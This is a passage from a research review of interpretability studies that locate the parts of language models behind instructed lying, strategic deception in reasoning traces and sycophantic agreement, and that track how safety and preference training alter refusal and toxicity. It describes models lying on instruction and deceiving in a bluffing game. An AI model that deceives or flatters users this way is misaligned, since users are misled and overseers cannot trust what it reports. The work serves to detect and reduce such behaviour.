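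Huan and colleagues worked mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They began with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at each layer to show which token that layer favors. When the prompt asked for a lie about Australia's capital, the later layers favored false answers such as Sydney at the chat template tokens that precede the answer.

They then zeroed five neighboring MLP layers at a time at the template tokens and averaged the results over 200 prompts. Zeroing groups within layers 1 to 15 had the largest effect and often made the model tell the truth. The same ablations had much less effect when the prompt asked for a true answer. They also blocked attention between particular positions and found that the subject of the question reaches the template tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the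 last position around layer 13.

To find individual heads, they zeroed each head in turn and selected the one whose removal reduced lying most. They then searched for the best second head with the first still zeroed, and so on. Finding 12 heads takes about 12,200 runs per prompt, but the search can find a backup head that starts working only after an earlier head is zeroed. It can still miss two heads if each fully compensates for the loss of the other.

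Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the level of ordinary hallucination. When told to invent an answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model said he was a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads turned off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

These results are good evidence that the model needs the heads to lie on instruction. They are weaker evidence that the heads are specific to lying, because Huan and colleagues do not compare them with random sets of heads of the same size. The heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, since a model that no longer processed the word "lie" in its prompt would also answer truthfully.

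Their steering result partly answers this objection. They used 200 pairs of lying and honest prompts to find the main direction in which activations differed, then shifted activations along it in layers 10 to 15. This raised honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model was told to lie, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. Steering also made the model more honest in a simulated sales conversation that gave it a motive to lie but no instruction to. At the same level of honesty, the steered agent sold more than an agent made honest only by its prompt.

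The ablations had their effect in layers 1 to 15, but activations lay furthest along the lying direction in layers 15 to 30. Huan and colleagues distinguish three stages: layers 0 to 10 process the question, layers 10 to 15 form the lie, and later layers refine it. A simpler explanation for the mismatch is that the residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, so a signal stays readable long after the layers that produced it. The layer scan is also less reliable than the ablations because it shows only one example topic. The MLP ablations covered only the template tokens, so they do not show what the late layers do while the model writes the lie.

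### Choosing to deceive

Reasoning models write many sentences before they act, so a researcher also has to find out when the deception starts. Merrill and Srivastava keep the first *k* sentences of the reasoning, sample 50 continuations, and compute

*p*(*k*) = share of continuations that end in deception.

If *p* is 0.20 after sentence 11 and 0.62 after sentence 12, the model commits to deception at sentence 12. The jump must exceed 0.3, about three standard errors for the difference between two such estimates. A binary search finds its rough location, and further samples narrow it down. Human readers mostly agreed with the results. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the identified sentence, and in 79% when the excerpt included it.

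However, only 16% to 58% of deceptive traces contained such a jump, depending on the model. The results on heads therefore cover cases where one sentence makes a large difference, and may not apply to deception that builds gradually or is likely from the start. Sycophancy can also develop during reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes predicted it with 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, and were 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate later in the reasoning.

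Merrill and Srivastava rank attention heads by attribution patching, pairing each deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same reasoning. Their metric is the deceptive sentence's average negative log-probability per token, and they sum each head's scores over all the tokens in that sentence. They then patch honest activations into the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on heads, and keep the smallest set that at least halves the typical token probability of deceptive sentences in a bluffing card game. The sets contain 8 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B, 32 in R1-Distill Qwen-7B, 64 in R1-Distill Qwen-14B and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads.

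The table gives the percentage drop in typical token probability on new examples. The last column uses the selected heads, but with activations from unrelated deceptive sentences.

| Model | Task | Selected heads, honest activations | Layer-matched random heads | Selected heads, deceptive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | Card game | 57.6 | 12.4 | 32.5 |
| | Other tasks | 52.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
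| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | Card game | 53.2 | 9.1 | 34.3 |
| | Other tasks | 48.2 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | Card game | 45.5 | 3.8 | 34.2 |
| | Other tasks | 30.7 | 4.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Card game | 75.4 | 25.2 | 67.1 |
| | Other tasks | 77.3 | 31.4 | 69.1 |

The selected heads clearly beat random heads from the same layers, even on tasks not used to select them. But much of the effect doesn't depend on honesty. In GPT-OSS-20B, activations from other deceptive sentences had almost as much effect as honest ones, probably because activations from any other sentence make one exact sentence less likely. Merrill and Srivastava make this point, noting that the other deceptive sentences come from different situations. A fairer control would be a different deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning.

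The metric also makes the behavioral effect hard to judge. Halving the probability of every token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive using different words. In a direct test on R1-Distill Qwen-7B, steering the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the shared reasoning reduced deception from 63.0% to 51.9%, averaged over the tasks.

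Patching confirms that attribution patching found a useful set of heads. But Merrill and Srivastava never patched heads one at a time, so their results can't confirm how the heads rank within that set or reveal important heads that attribution patching scored too low.

### Giving way to an objection

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that separates cases where the model changed its answer after an objection from cases where it kept its answer. They used eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and four kinds of objection with five wordings each. For every question that produced both outcomes, they took the difference between the two outcomes' average activations at the last prompt token, then averaged these differences over questions. They tested the direction only on held-out questions.

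Before collecting data, the researchers set an AUROC of 0.70 as the threshold for a usable capitulation direction. All five models below 7 billion parameters missed it, scoring 0.57 to 0.68, and the three larger models passed. This extended *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which had left open whether larger models have such a direction. The researchers then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the eight models.

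| Model | AUROC | Flips before ablation | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest score had a clear effect, removing about a quarter of the flips. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had also separated the outcomes better than chance but had no clear effect, so Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance and statistical significance does not.

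Three models are too few to establish that rule, and one of the two null results is weak. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may work as well as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama-3.1-8B rules out an effect that large, although 13% of the model's outputs fell into repetitive loops both with and without the ablation. Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but its direction was not ablated.

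Amnesic probing and ablating a single direction can both leave part of the signal in place, so a null result from either doesn't show that the model doesn't need the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends checking for leftover signal by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

Part of the probe's success may also come from the wording of the objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of first-layer heads separated flips from holds better than their own chance threshold, compared with 25% of heads in the middle third of the network. First-layer heads have processed the text too little to encode whether the model will give way, so they must be responding to the type of objection. The residual-stream direction comes from the same comparisons and could have the same problem. This complicates searches such as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which uses probes to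 decide which heads to steer.

Even the effect in Qwen2.5-7B needs another test. The ablation experiment counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether the ablation also made the model less willing to correct its mistakes.

### Registering an error and agreeing anyway

Pandey asks whether a model that agrees with a false belief has missed the error or has detected it and agreed anyway. He ranks attention heads by how much their output changes, without using gradients or interventions, so the ranking, like a probe, measures the information a head carries rather than its effect on the model's behavior. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for judging false statements.

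In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 13 shared heads raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). These heads therefore help the model avoid agreeing with mistaken users. They also carry information about whether an isolated statement is false, but the model does not need them to make that judgment.

The effect does not hold in every model. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance for an even mix of true and false statements, so this lack of change cannot show that the heads are unnecessary for judging truth.

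Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The patching effects correlated with his scores at 0.41 to 0.61. He treats this as validation, but the scores account for only 17% to 37% of the variance in the effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, how much sycophancy and lying appear to overlap depends on the method. The two behaviors share 21 of their top 32 heads when heads are ranked by output, but only 3 of their top 15 when ranked by patching effect, which is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance.

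Patching and ablation disagree in Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. Patching the shared heads restored only 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, though random heads restored far less. Replacing the same heads' outputs with their averages did not cause the damage it caused in Mistral-7B. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other heads act as backups. That fits Llama-3.1-70B, where the change was small. It fits Llama-3.3-70B less well, because the measure moved by 20% in the opposite direction, compared with 3% for random heads, and backups can hide a head's effect but do not normally reverse it.

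Removing Pandey's sycophancy direction from the residual stream makes models more sycophantic. In Gemma-2-27B, agreement with wrong users rose from 10.5% to 100%. Removing Aamir and Bin Adil's direction made Qwen2.5-7B give in to users less. These results are compatible because the two directions come from different comparisons. Pandey compares wrong users with right ones, so the resulting direction indicates that the user has made an error. Aamir and Bin Adil's direction indicates that the model is about to give in, because they compare cases where the model changes its answer with cases where it keeps it.

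The claim that models represent a user's error when they agree with it needs evidence from cases where they agree. Gemma-2-2B disagreed with most wrong users, so its average signal could come mainly from those prompts. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every wrong user in the test set. A probe trained on its sycophancy prompts still distinguished false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. It is less clear how the model overrides the information the probe detected, because zeroing its heads had an unexpected effect.

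Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion involves many of the same heads as agreement with factual errors, but that the two have nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. How much the two kinds of sycophancy share depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other lost 0.06 to 0.07 AUROC in Gemma-3-12B and 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

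### Other misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested sycophancy and six related biases in five model families. The cues include a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, wrongly labeled examples, and a fake earlier answer from the model itself. They measured whether a cue changed a correct multiple-choice answer to the letter the cue favored. For each cue, they computed the difference in average activation between prompts where the model switched its answer and prompts where it resisted the cue. They then tested this difference as a probe and as a steering direction on datasets they had not used to fit it.

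| Model | Average AUROC | Flipped answers recovered by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 20.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 14.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 13.2% |

Random directions recovered less than 5%. Models with better probes tended to recover more answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. This correlation fits Aamir and Bin Adil's rule, but with five models it could easily be chance. The steering strength also differed between models by a factor of up to 80.

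Probing and steering disagree more when a direction for one cue is applied to another. Among four of the cues, another cue's direction predicted flips well in Qwen (average AUROC 0.79) but hardly better than chance in Llama (0.55). A researcher using only probes would conclude that the cues share a mechanism in Qwen but not in Llama. Yet across all the cues, steering with another cue's direction recovered about three quarters as many answers as steering with the cue's own direction in both models (13.3% against 18.5% in Qwen, and 21.9% against 29.2% in Llama). These recovery rates are for steering strengths chosen to maximize recovery, without the usual limit on damage to correct answers.

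Much of this susceptibility appears after pretraining. In four of the five families, the base model flipped less than 5% as often as the chat model, and its activations held little information about the cue. In the fifth, Qwen, the base model flipped more often than the chat model.

In all five chat models, the probes did best between 55% and 74% of the way through the network. Gupta and colleagues steered every layer at once, so they did not test whether the layers in that range matter most. Their results also apply only to answers given as a single letter. In a pilot with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and largely different.

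### How far the methods agree

The table shows which components each study tested with each kind of method. Tiwari and colleagues required a model to answer factual questions falsely, so their experiment counts as lying on instruction.

| Study | Metric | Gradient | Patching | Ablation | Probe or direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Probability of the truth; rated quality of the lie | – | – | MLP layers, attention, heads | Residual stream |
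| Tiwari and colleagues | Score of "True" minus "False" | Learned features | – | Learned features | Learned features |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Likelihood of one deceptive sentence | Heads | Sets of heads | – | Attention patterns, last layer |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Judged flips | – | – | Residual direction | Residual stream, heads |
| Pandey | Agreement rate; logit gap | Heads, without figures | Heads | Heads, residual direction | Residual stream |
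| Gupta and colleagues | Changed answer letter | – | – | – | Residual stream |

The methods agree best on broad questions. Heads or directions chosen without intervening usually have more effect than random ones for instructed lying, chosen deception and sycophancy. The methods agree much less on which layer or individual heads matter, and on whether a head supports or opposes a behavior. Some of that disagreement comes from comparing different behaviors, but Pandey's head scores and patching effects correlate only moderately even for the same heads and behavior.

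None of these studies applies all four methods (a gradient score, patching, ablation and a probe) to the same components. Tiwari and colleagues come closest, applying three of them to sparse-autoencoder features, but their gradient score is gradient magnitude, which does not estimate the effect of an ablation. Pandey reports that attribution patching reproduces his ranking of heads, but he gives correlations only for activation patching. His probes also take the whole residual stream as input instead of single heads.

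A complete comparison would take little compute in a small model. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so patching and ablating each one on 30 pairs of prompts would take about 12,600 runs. Attribution patching and a probe for each head would add little to that.

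## What safety and preference training changes: swapping parts between models

Most of the experiments so far compare two prompts in one model. To find out what safety or preference training changed, researchers instead run the same prompt through a base model and a tuned version of it. They move activations or weights from one model into the other and measure how much of the trained behavior moves with them.

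### Same prompt, different weights

The two models need the same architecture, so that every part of one has a counterpart in the other. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, define a score for each kind of swap. With *m* for the metric and *c* for the component,

activation score = [*m*(base, with *c*'s activation from tuned) − *m*(base)] / [*m*(tuned) − *m*(base)]

weight score = [*m*(base, with *c*'s weights from tuned) − *m*(base)] / [*m*(tuned) − *m*(base)]

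Suppose the refusal gap on a harmful request is −3 in the base model and +5 in the tuned one. If copying one MLP block's weights from the tuned model into the base model raises the gap to −1, the block's weight score is 2/8, or 0.25.

Patching between a harmful and a harmless prompt finds components that respond to the harm, including any that already did so before safety training. Swapping between models on a single prompt leaves those out, because their activations are the same in both models. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes an early example, in which researchers moved attention-head outputs from fine-tuned models into the base model. They found that fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text.

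Swapping a component's activations between models also carries over the effects of every earlier weight change, while swapping its weights transfers only the change to that component. However, replacing the whole residual stream after a given layer, at every token position, gives the same result as transplanting the embeddings and all layers up to that point, because all later computation depends only on that residual stream.

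The effect of an activation swap also depends on which token positions are swapped. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 on textbook summaries. The measured score was −0.12 in the base model and −0.50 in the tuned one. Replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's at the positions of the text hardly changed the base model's score at any of 12 layers. Replacing them at the positions after the text, at layer 12, moved the score to −0.50, the same as the tuned model's.

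*KV-Cache Patching* takes the keys and values that a tuned model's attention heads store for each position in the prompt and copies them into the unmodified base model. For the conventions and dispositions tested, this was enough to produce the behavior in the base model. Capabilities mostly required the tuned weights during generation as well.

Hybrids of two models can also behave like neither of them. In Apertus, the other model in *Represented but misread*, one swap lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the tuned model's own score was −0.04. A large effect is therefore hard to interpret without the tuned model's score.

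### Preference pairs in a small Llama model

Chaudhury swapped activations layer by layer between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Moving the tuned model's activations into the base model raised the base model's margin in favor of the preferred answers. The effect was largest in the middle of the 16 layers and small in the early and late ones.

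The small effect of swapping at late layers is surprising. Swapping the whole residual stream at the last layer would leave almost nothing of the base model except the output matrix, so the effect should be close to the full difference between the models. Either the swap covered only part of the residual stream, or the middle-layer hybrids had a larger margin than the tuned model.

A LASSO regression, which penalizes large coefficients and sets many to zero, then predicted the effect on each pair from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation of the middle-layer peak, but the negative sign means that the effect was smaller when the two models' layer-8 activations were further apart. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, and distances at neighboring layers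 are probably correlated.

Chaudhury also split the tuned activations at layer 9 into principal components and moved only the top four. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. This similarity is more impressive if the four components account for little of the variance. Their share is about 15% according to the text, but the table of results lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the second figure is the share, the swap moved almost everything, and we would expect a nearly identical effect.

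A shift of 160 in log-probability multiplies the preferred answer's relative probability by about 10⁶⁹, which raises the question of whether training accounts for the whole effect. Activations recorded on preferred answers raised the margin, and those recorded on rejected answers lowered it. These activations contain information about the answer's own words, so part of the effect could come from the text instead of from training. Patching the base model's own activations for a preferred answer into its run on the rejected one would test this.

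A stricter low-rank test splits the difference between the two models' activations into separate directions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) ran this test on a model fine-tuned for a task unrelated to alignment. Swapping 16 of these directions at one layer recovered about 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance. Even if Chaudhury's low-rank result holds, compact changes may therefore be common in fine-tuning rather than specific to alignment.

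Chaudhury acknowledges that one model family and part of one dataset are a narrow basis for general claims. The results also can't be attributed to preference training specifically, because Chaudhury describes the tuned model as trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers.

### Transplanting refusal weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moved weights instead of activations between models in two pairs. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version trained to refuse harmful requests. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-tuned Llama. They kept only prompts that the tuned model refused and the base model answered, and they read all the hybrid models' answers themselves.

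Across three benchmarks and both pairs, replacing all the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals of harmful requests as replacing all the attention weights. These tests had at most 30 prompts each, so Zong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the first pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The tuned model refused all of them and the base model refused none.

| Weights moved into the base model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
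|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| Attention and MLP weights, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP weights, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights account for more of the refusal behavior, but there are many more of them. Based on the models' published dimensions, the MLP matrices have about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in the Qwen-based pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. The ratio of 61 to 8 refusals is therefore close to what we would expect if each weight mattered equally. Transplanting equal numbers of weights would be a fairer test of whether refusal depends more on MLP weights.

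The claim about depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches. In two of the six, they tied on refusals and came first only on the tie-breaker, which was the number of other safe answers. In one of those two, on the Llama pair, no single block produced any refusals. In the other four searches, layers 8–11 led the next block by one prompt out of 30.

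The same block also produced the most refusals in the test with 100 prompts, but again by a small margin, with 13 compared with 11 for layers 20–23. The second half of this model transferred more refusal than the first, although layers 8–11 are in the first half. Refusal therefore seems to be spread over many layers, with a slight peak about a third of the way through the network.

The blocks' effects are not additive. On 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with seven. That drop is small, but in one 30-prompt test on the first pair, adding the last block reduced refusals from 24 to 19.

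These transplants test whether the weights are sufficient for refusal. Zong and colleagues did not report the reverse transplant, from the base model into the tuned one, which would test whether they are necessary.

### Three ways to train refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method affects which components carry refusal. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning; supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request is safe; and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then patched between harmful and harmless prompts within each trained model, rather than swapping parts between models, and compared the results.

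In all nine models, patching the residual stream had its largest effect in late layers. This is weak evidence that late layers compute refusal, because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers. If the patch covers the position where the model starts its answer, the effect must reach 100% by the end of the network, wherever the model computes refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested individual heads and MLP blocks, but only in the five layers with the largest effects. Their component results can therefore be used to compare training methods, but not to determine whether earlier components matter more.

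In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 had the strongest effect after supervised fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal (−0.33 on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between the prompts). After training with reasoning, the MLP block in layer 31 had the strongest effect, and it supported refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three methods.

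The differences may not all come from the training method. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the ORPO models trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the others trained on 20,000. Some rankings also depended heavily on the prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompt pairs for Gemma, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 after training with reasoning, but at 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO.

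Attribution patching and activation patching often gave MLP blocks opposite signs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attribution patching captures direct effects and misses indirect ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient includes every path to the output. Curvature and cancellation can still reverse an estimate's sign.

The formulas in their appendix suggest a simpler possibility, that the two scores can have opposite signs even when the methods agree. In the first section's example, the patch lowers the refusal gap from 6 to 1, and the harmless prompt's gap is −4. Their activation patching score for this patch is (1 − 6)/(−4 − 6) = +0.5. Their attribution formula estimates only the numerator, so even a perfect estimate would be −5. This would not explain a sign flip if they divided both scores by the same difference before comparing them.

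### Why weights can matter in the middle and activations late

Zong and colleagues found the strongest single block of weights about a third of the way through the network, while Nguyen and colleagues found the largest activation effects near the end. Both can be true of the same model. For example, training might change layers 8 to 12 so that each adds 0.2 to a "refuse" signal on harmful requests, while layer 28, which training leaves unchanged, adds five times that signal to the refusal gap.

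| Part moved from the tuned model into the base model | Change in the refusal gap |
|---|---|
| Weights of any one of layers 8–12 | +1 |
| Weights of layer 28 | 0 |
| Output of any one of layers 8–12 | +1 |
| Output of layer 28 | +5 |

Layer 28 ranks first in the activation swap because its output combines the effects of all five earlier layers, but last in the weight swap because its weights are the same in both models.

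Sun and colleagues found a similar division of functions for instruction following. The weights that best restored an internal instruction-following signal were in early layers, heads in the middle layers combined and routed the signal, and later components turned it into text. They used weight swaps to find the sources and activation swaps to find where the signal took effect.

Swapping every neuron's weights separately would take too much compute, so they screened neurons with a gradient estimate:

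weight effect ≈ Σ (tuned weight − base weight) × ∂*m*/∂(weight).

This method applies the idea of attribution patching to weights. Unlike gradient magnitude, it accounts for how far training moved each weight. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues swapped only the query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. The swaps would therefore miss the effect of any changes training made to a head's keys or values.

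Late weights can also matter in a way that single transplants miss. Suppose training had also changed layer 28, which ignored the signal in the base model. Moving only the early weights would then have no effect, and neither would moving only layer 28, but moving both would produce refusal. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests for this by comparing the same late-layer swap after base and tuned early layers:

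[*m*(tuned early, tuned late) − *m*(tuned early, base late)] − [*m*(base early, tuned late) − *m*(base early, base late)].

The result is zero if the late changes work equally well after either set of early layers. In the example it is 5 because the late changes work only after the tuned early layers.

Zong and colleagues' results are consistent with such interactions. Transplanting the MLP weights alone produced 61 refusals and transplanting the attention weights alone produced 8, so at least 31 of the tuned model's 100 refusals did not appear in either hybrid. Those refusals may depend on both kinds of weight together, or on weights that neither transplant included.

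This does not prove that the example explains the difference between the two refusal studies, which used different models and different kinds of comparison. Swapping both weights and activations in the same pair of models would test that explanation directly. Zong and colleagues plan to add activation-level methods to their work.

### Toxic neurons and preference training

Whether preference training works through a few identifiable neurons is a matter of dispute in research on toxic language. Both sides studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers by minimizing

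loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(preferred)/*p*₀(preferred)) − log(*p*(rejected)/*p*₀(rejected))]).

Here *p* is the probability under the model being trained, *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to departures from the original. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 Medium's activations to recognize toxic comments. They picked the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

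DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every parameter in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. But the neurons were less active, and Lee and colleagues concluded that many small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate them. The model kept the ability to produce toxic text, and reactivating the neurons made it do so again.

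Subtracting a neuron's vector shows that its direction affects toxicity, but not how much of DPO's effect passes through that neuron. Lee and colleagues chose the size of the subtraction to match the DPO model's perplexity, so the subtraction could be much larger than the neuron's normal contribution.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this by swapping activations. They selected 256 toxic neurons with a similar probe, set each one's activation in the original model to its average value after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, the patched model should produce almost as little toxic text as the DPO model.

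| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four large groups patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 | 117% |

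The toxic neurons therefore account for about a quarter of the reduction in the model that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, and much less in two of the other three. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated the share at 31.8% by adding up changes along the probe's direction instead of patching.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across the whole network. A neuron contributes less to toxicity if its output vector points toward toxicity and its activation falls, or if its vector points away and its activation rises. They sorted the neurons that contributed less after DPO into four groups, by the direction of the vector and the sign of the original activation. Patching all four groups reproduced most or all of DPO's effect.

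This second result is weaker evidence than the first. The four groups together contain 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them because they had moved away from toxicity. Patching only these groups leaves out the neurons that moved the other way, which explains how patching could reduce toxicity more than DPO did. The result confirms that the effect is spread widely, but it doesn't show that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

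Despite their dispute, both studies found that DPO changes the weights very little and leaves the model able to produce toxic text. Reactivating a few neurons can be enough to bring toxicity back even if quieting them accounts for little of the original reduction, because many other neurons also contribute to that reduction. A probe found neurons that can cause toxic text, but only patching showed how little of DPO's effect depends on them.

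### Where preference updates help most

In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025, revised 2026), Chen, Dong and Zhang limited where DPO could change the model, instead of looking for the changes after training. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. They added adapters only to the attention blocks in a chosen range of layers, and trained them on 10,000 preference pairs with three random seeds per range.

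Before DPO training, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.6931. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss on held-out pairs fell to 0.6919 with adapters in layers 0–8 and to 0.6753 with adapters in layers 13–21, the best range. Both reductions were small, but the one from the middle layers was more than ten times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best range was layers 6–16, with a loss of 0.6559.

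Training adapters only in the middle third of the layers also gave a lower loss than spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. Unlike the comparison of MLP and attention transplants, this one controls for the number of weights.

Chen and colleagues also trained adapters in every layer and then switched off all but one third of them. The table gives the share of the improvement in loss that remained.

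| Adapters kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Early third | 16% | 50% |
| Middle third | 77% | 65% |
| Late third | 29% | 13% |

The middle third keeps the largest share of the improvement in both models, but the shares in each column add up to more than 100%. The thirds therefore partly duplicate one another, and their shares are not separate contributions to the improvement.

Chen and colleagues froze the MLP weights, so all this learning took place in attention blocks. Zong and colleagues recovered most refusal from MLP weights, but their models were tuned with different procedures. The location of a trained behavior may depend partly on which weights developers train, so a location found in one tuned model may not apply to another version of the same base model.

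The advantage of the middle layers is also less clear in the text the models write. On Qwen, neither language-model judges nor human readers clearly preferred adapters in the selected middle range or adapters in every layer. On Llama, two language-model judges preferred adapters in every layer, by 6 and 8 percentage points. They also preferred the equal-sized adapters spread over all layers to those in the middle third, even though those in the middle third had lower loss.

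Switching off adapters in Llama produced the same conflict between the loss and a judge's ratings. Judging by the loss, the middle layers matter most for preference training in this model. But removing the adapters in the early third lowered the judge's overall rating by 0.46 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.26 for the selected middle range, which suggests that the early layers matter most. These ratings come from a single training seed.

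## Using located components to steer behavior

Engineers often want to locate a behavior so they can change it, either by editing the weights or by steering, which changes activations while the model generates text. The components that a localization method ranks highest are sometimes good targets, but intervening elsewhere often works as well or better.

### Locating facts and editing them

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a denoising form of activation patching. The contrast run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings, so that the model can no longer complete the fact. The researchers then restore the original MLP activations in five neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the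 share of the correct answer's lost probability that returns.

They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the output matrix of one MLP block. With *p* for the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

(*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before).

Edits at a layer were generally no more successful for facts with larger tracing effects there, although they should have been if localization is a guide to where to intervene. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

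These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are stronger evidence. They covered four editing methods and several goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

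Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise, which closely matches the tracing experiment. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

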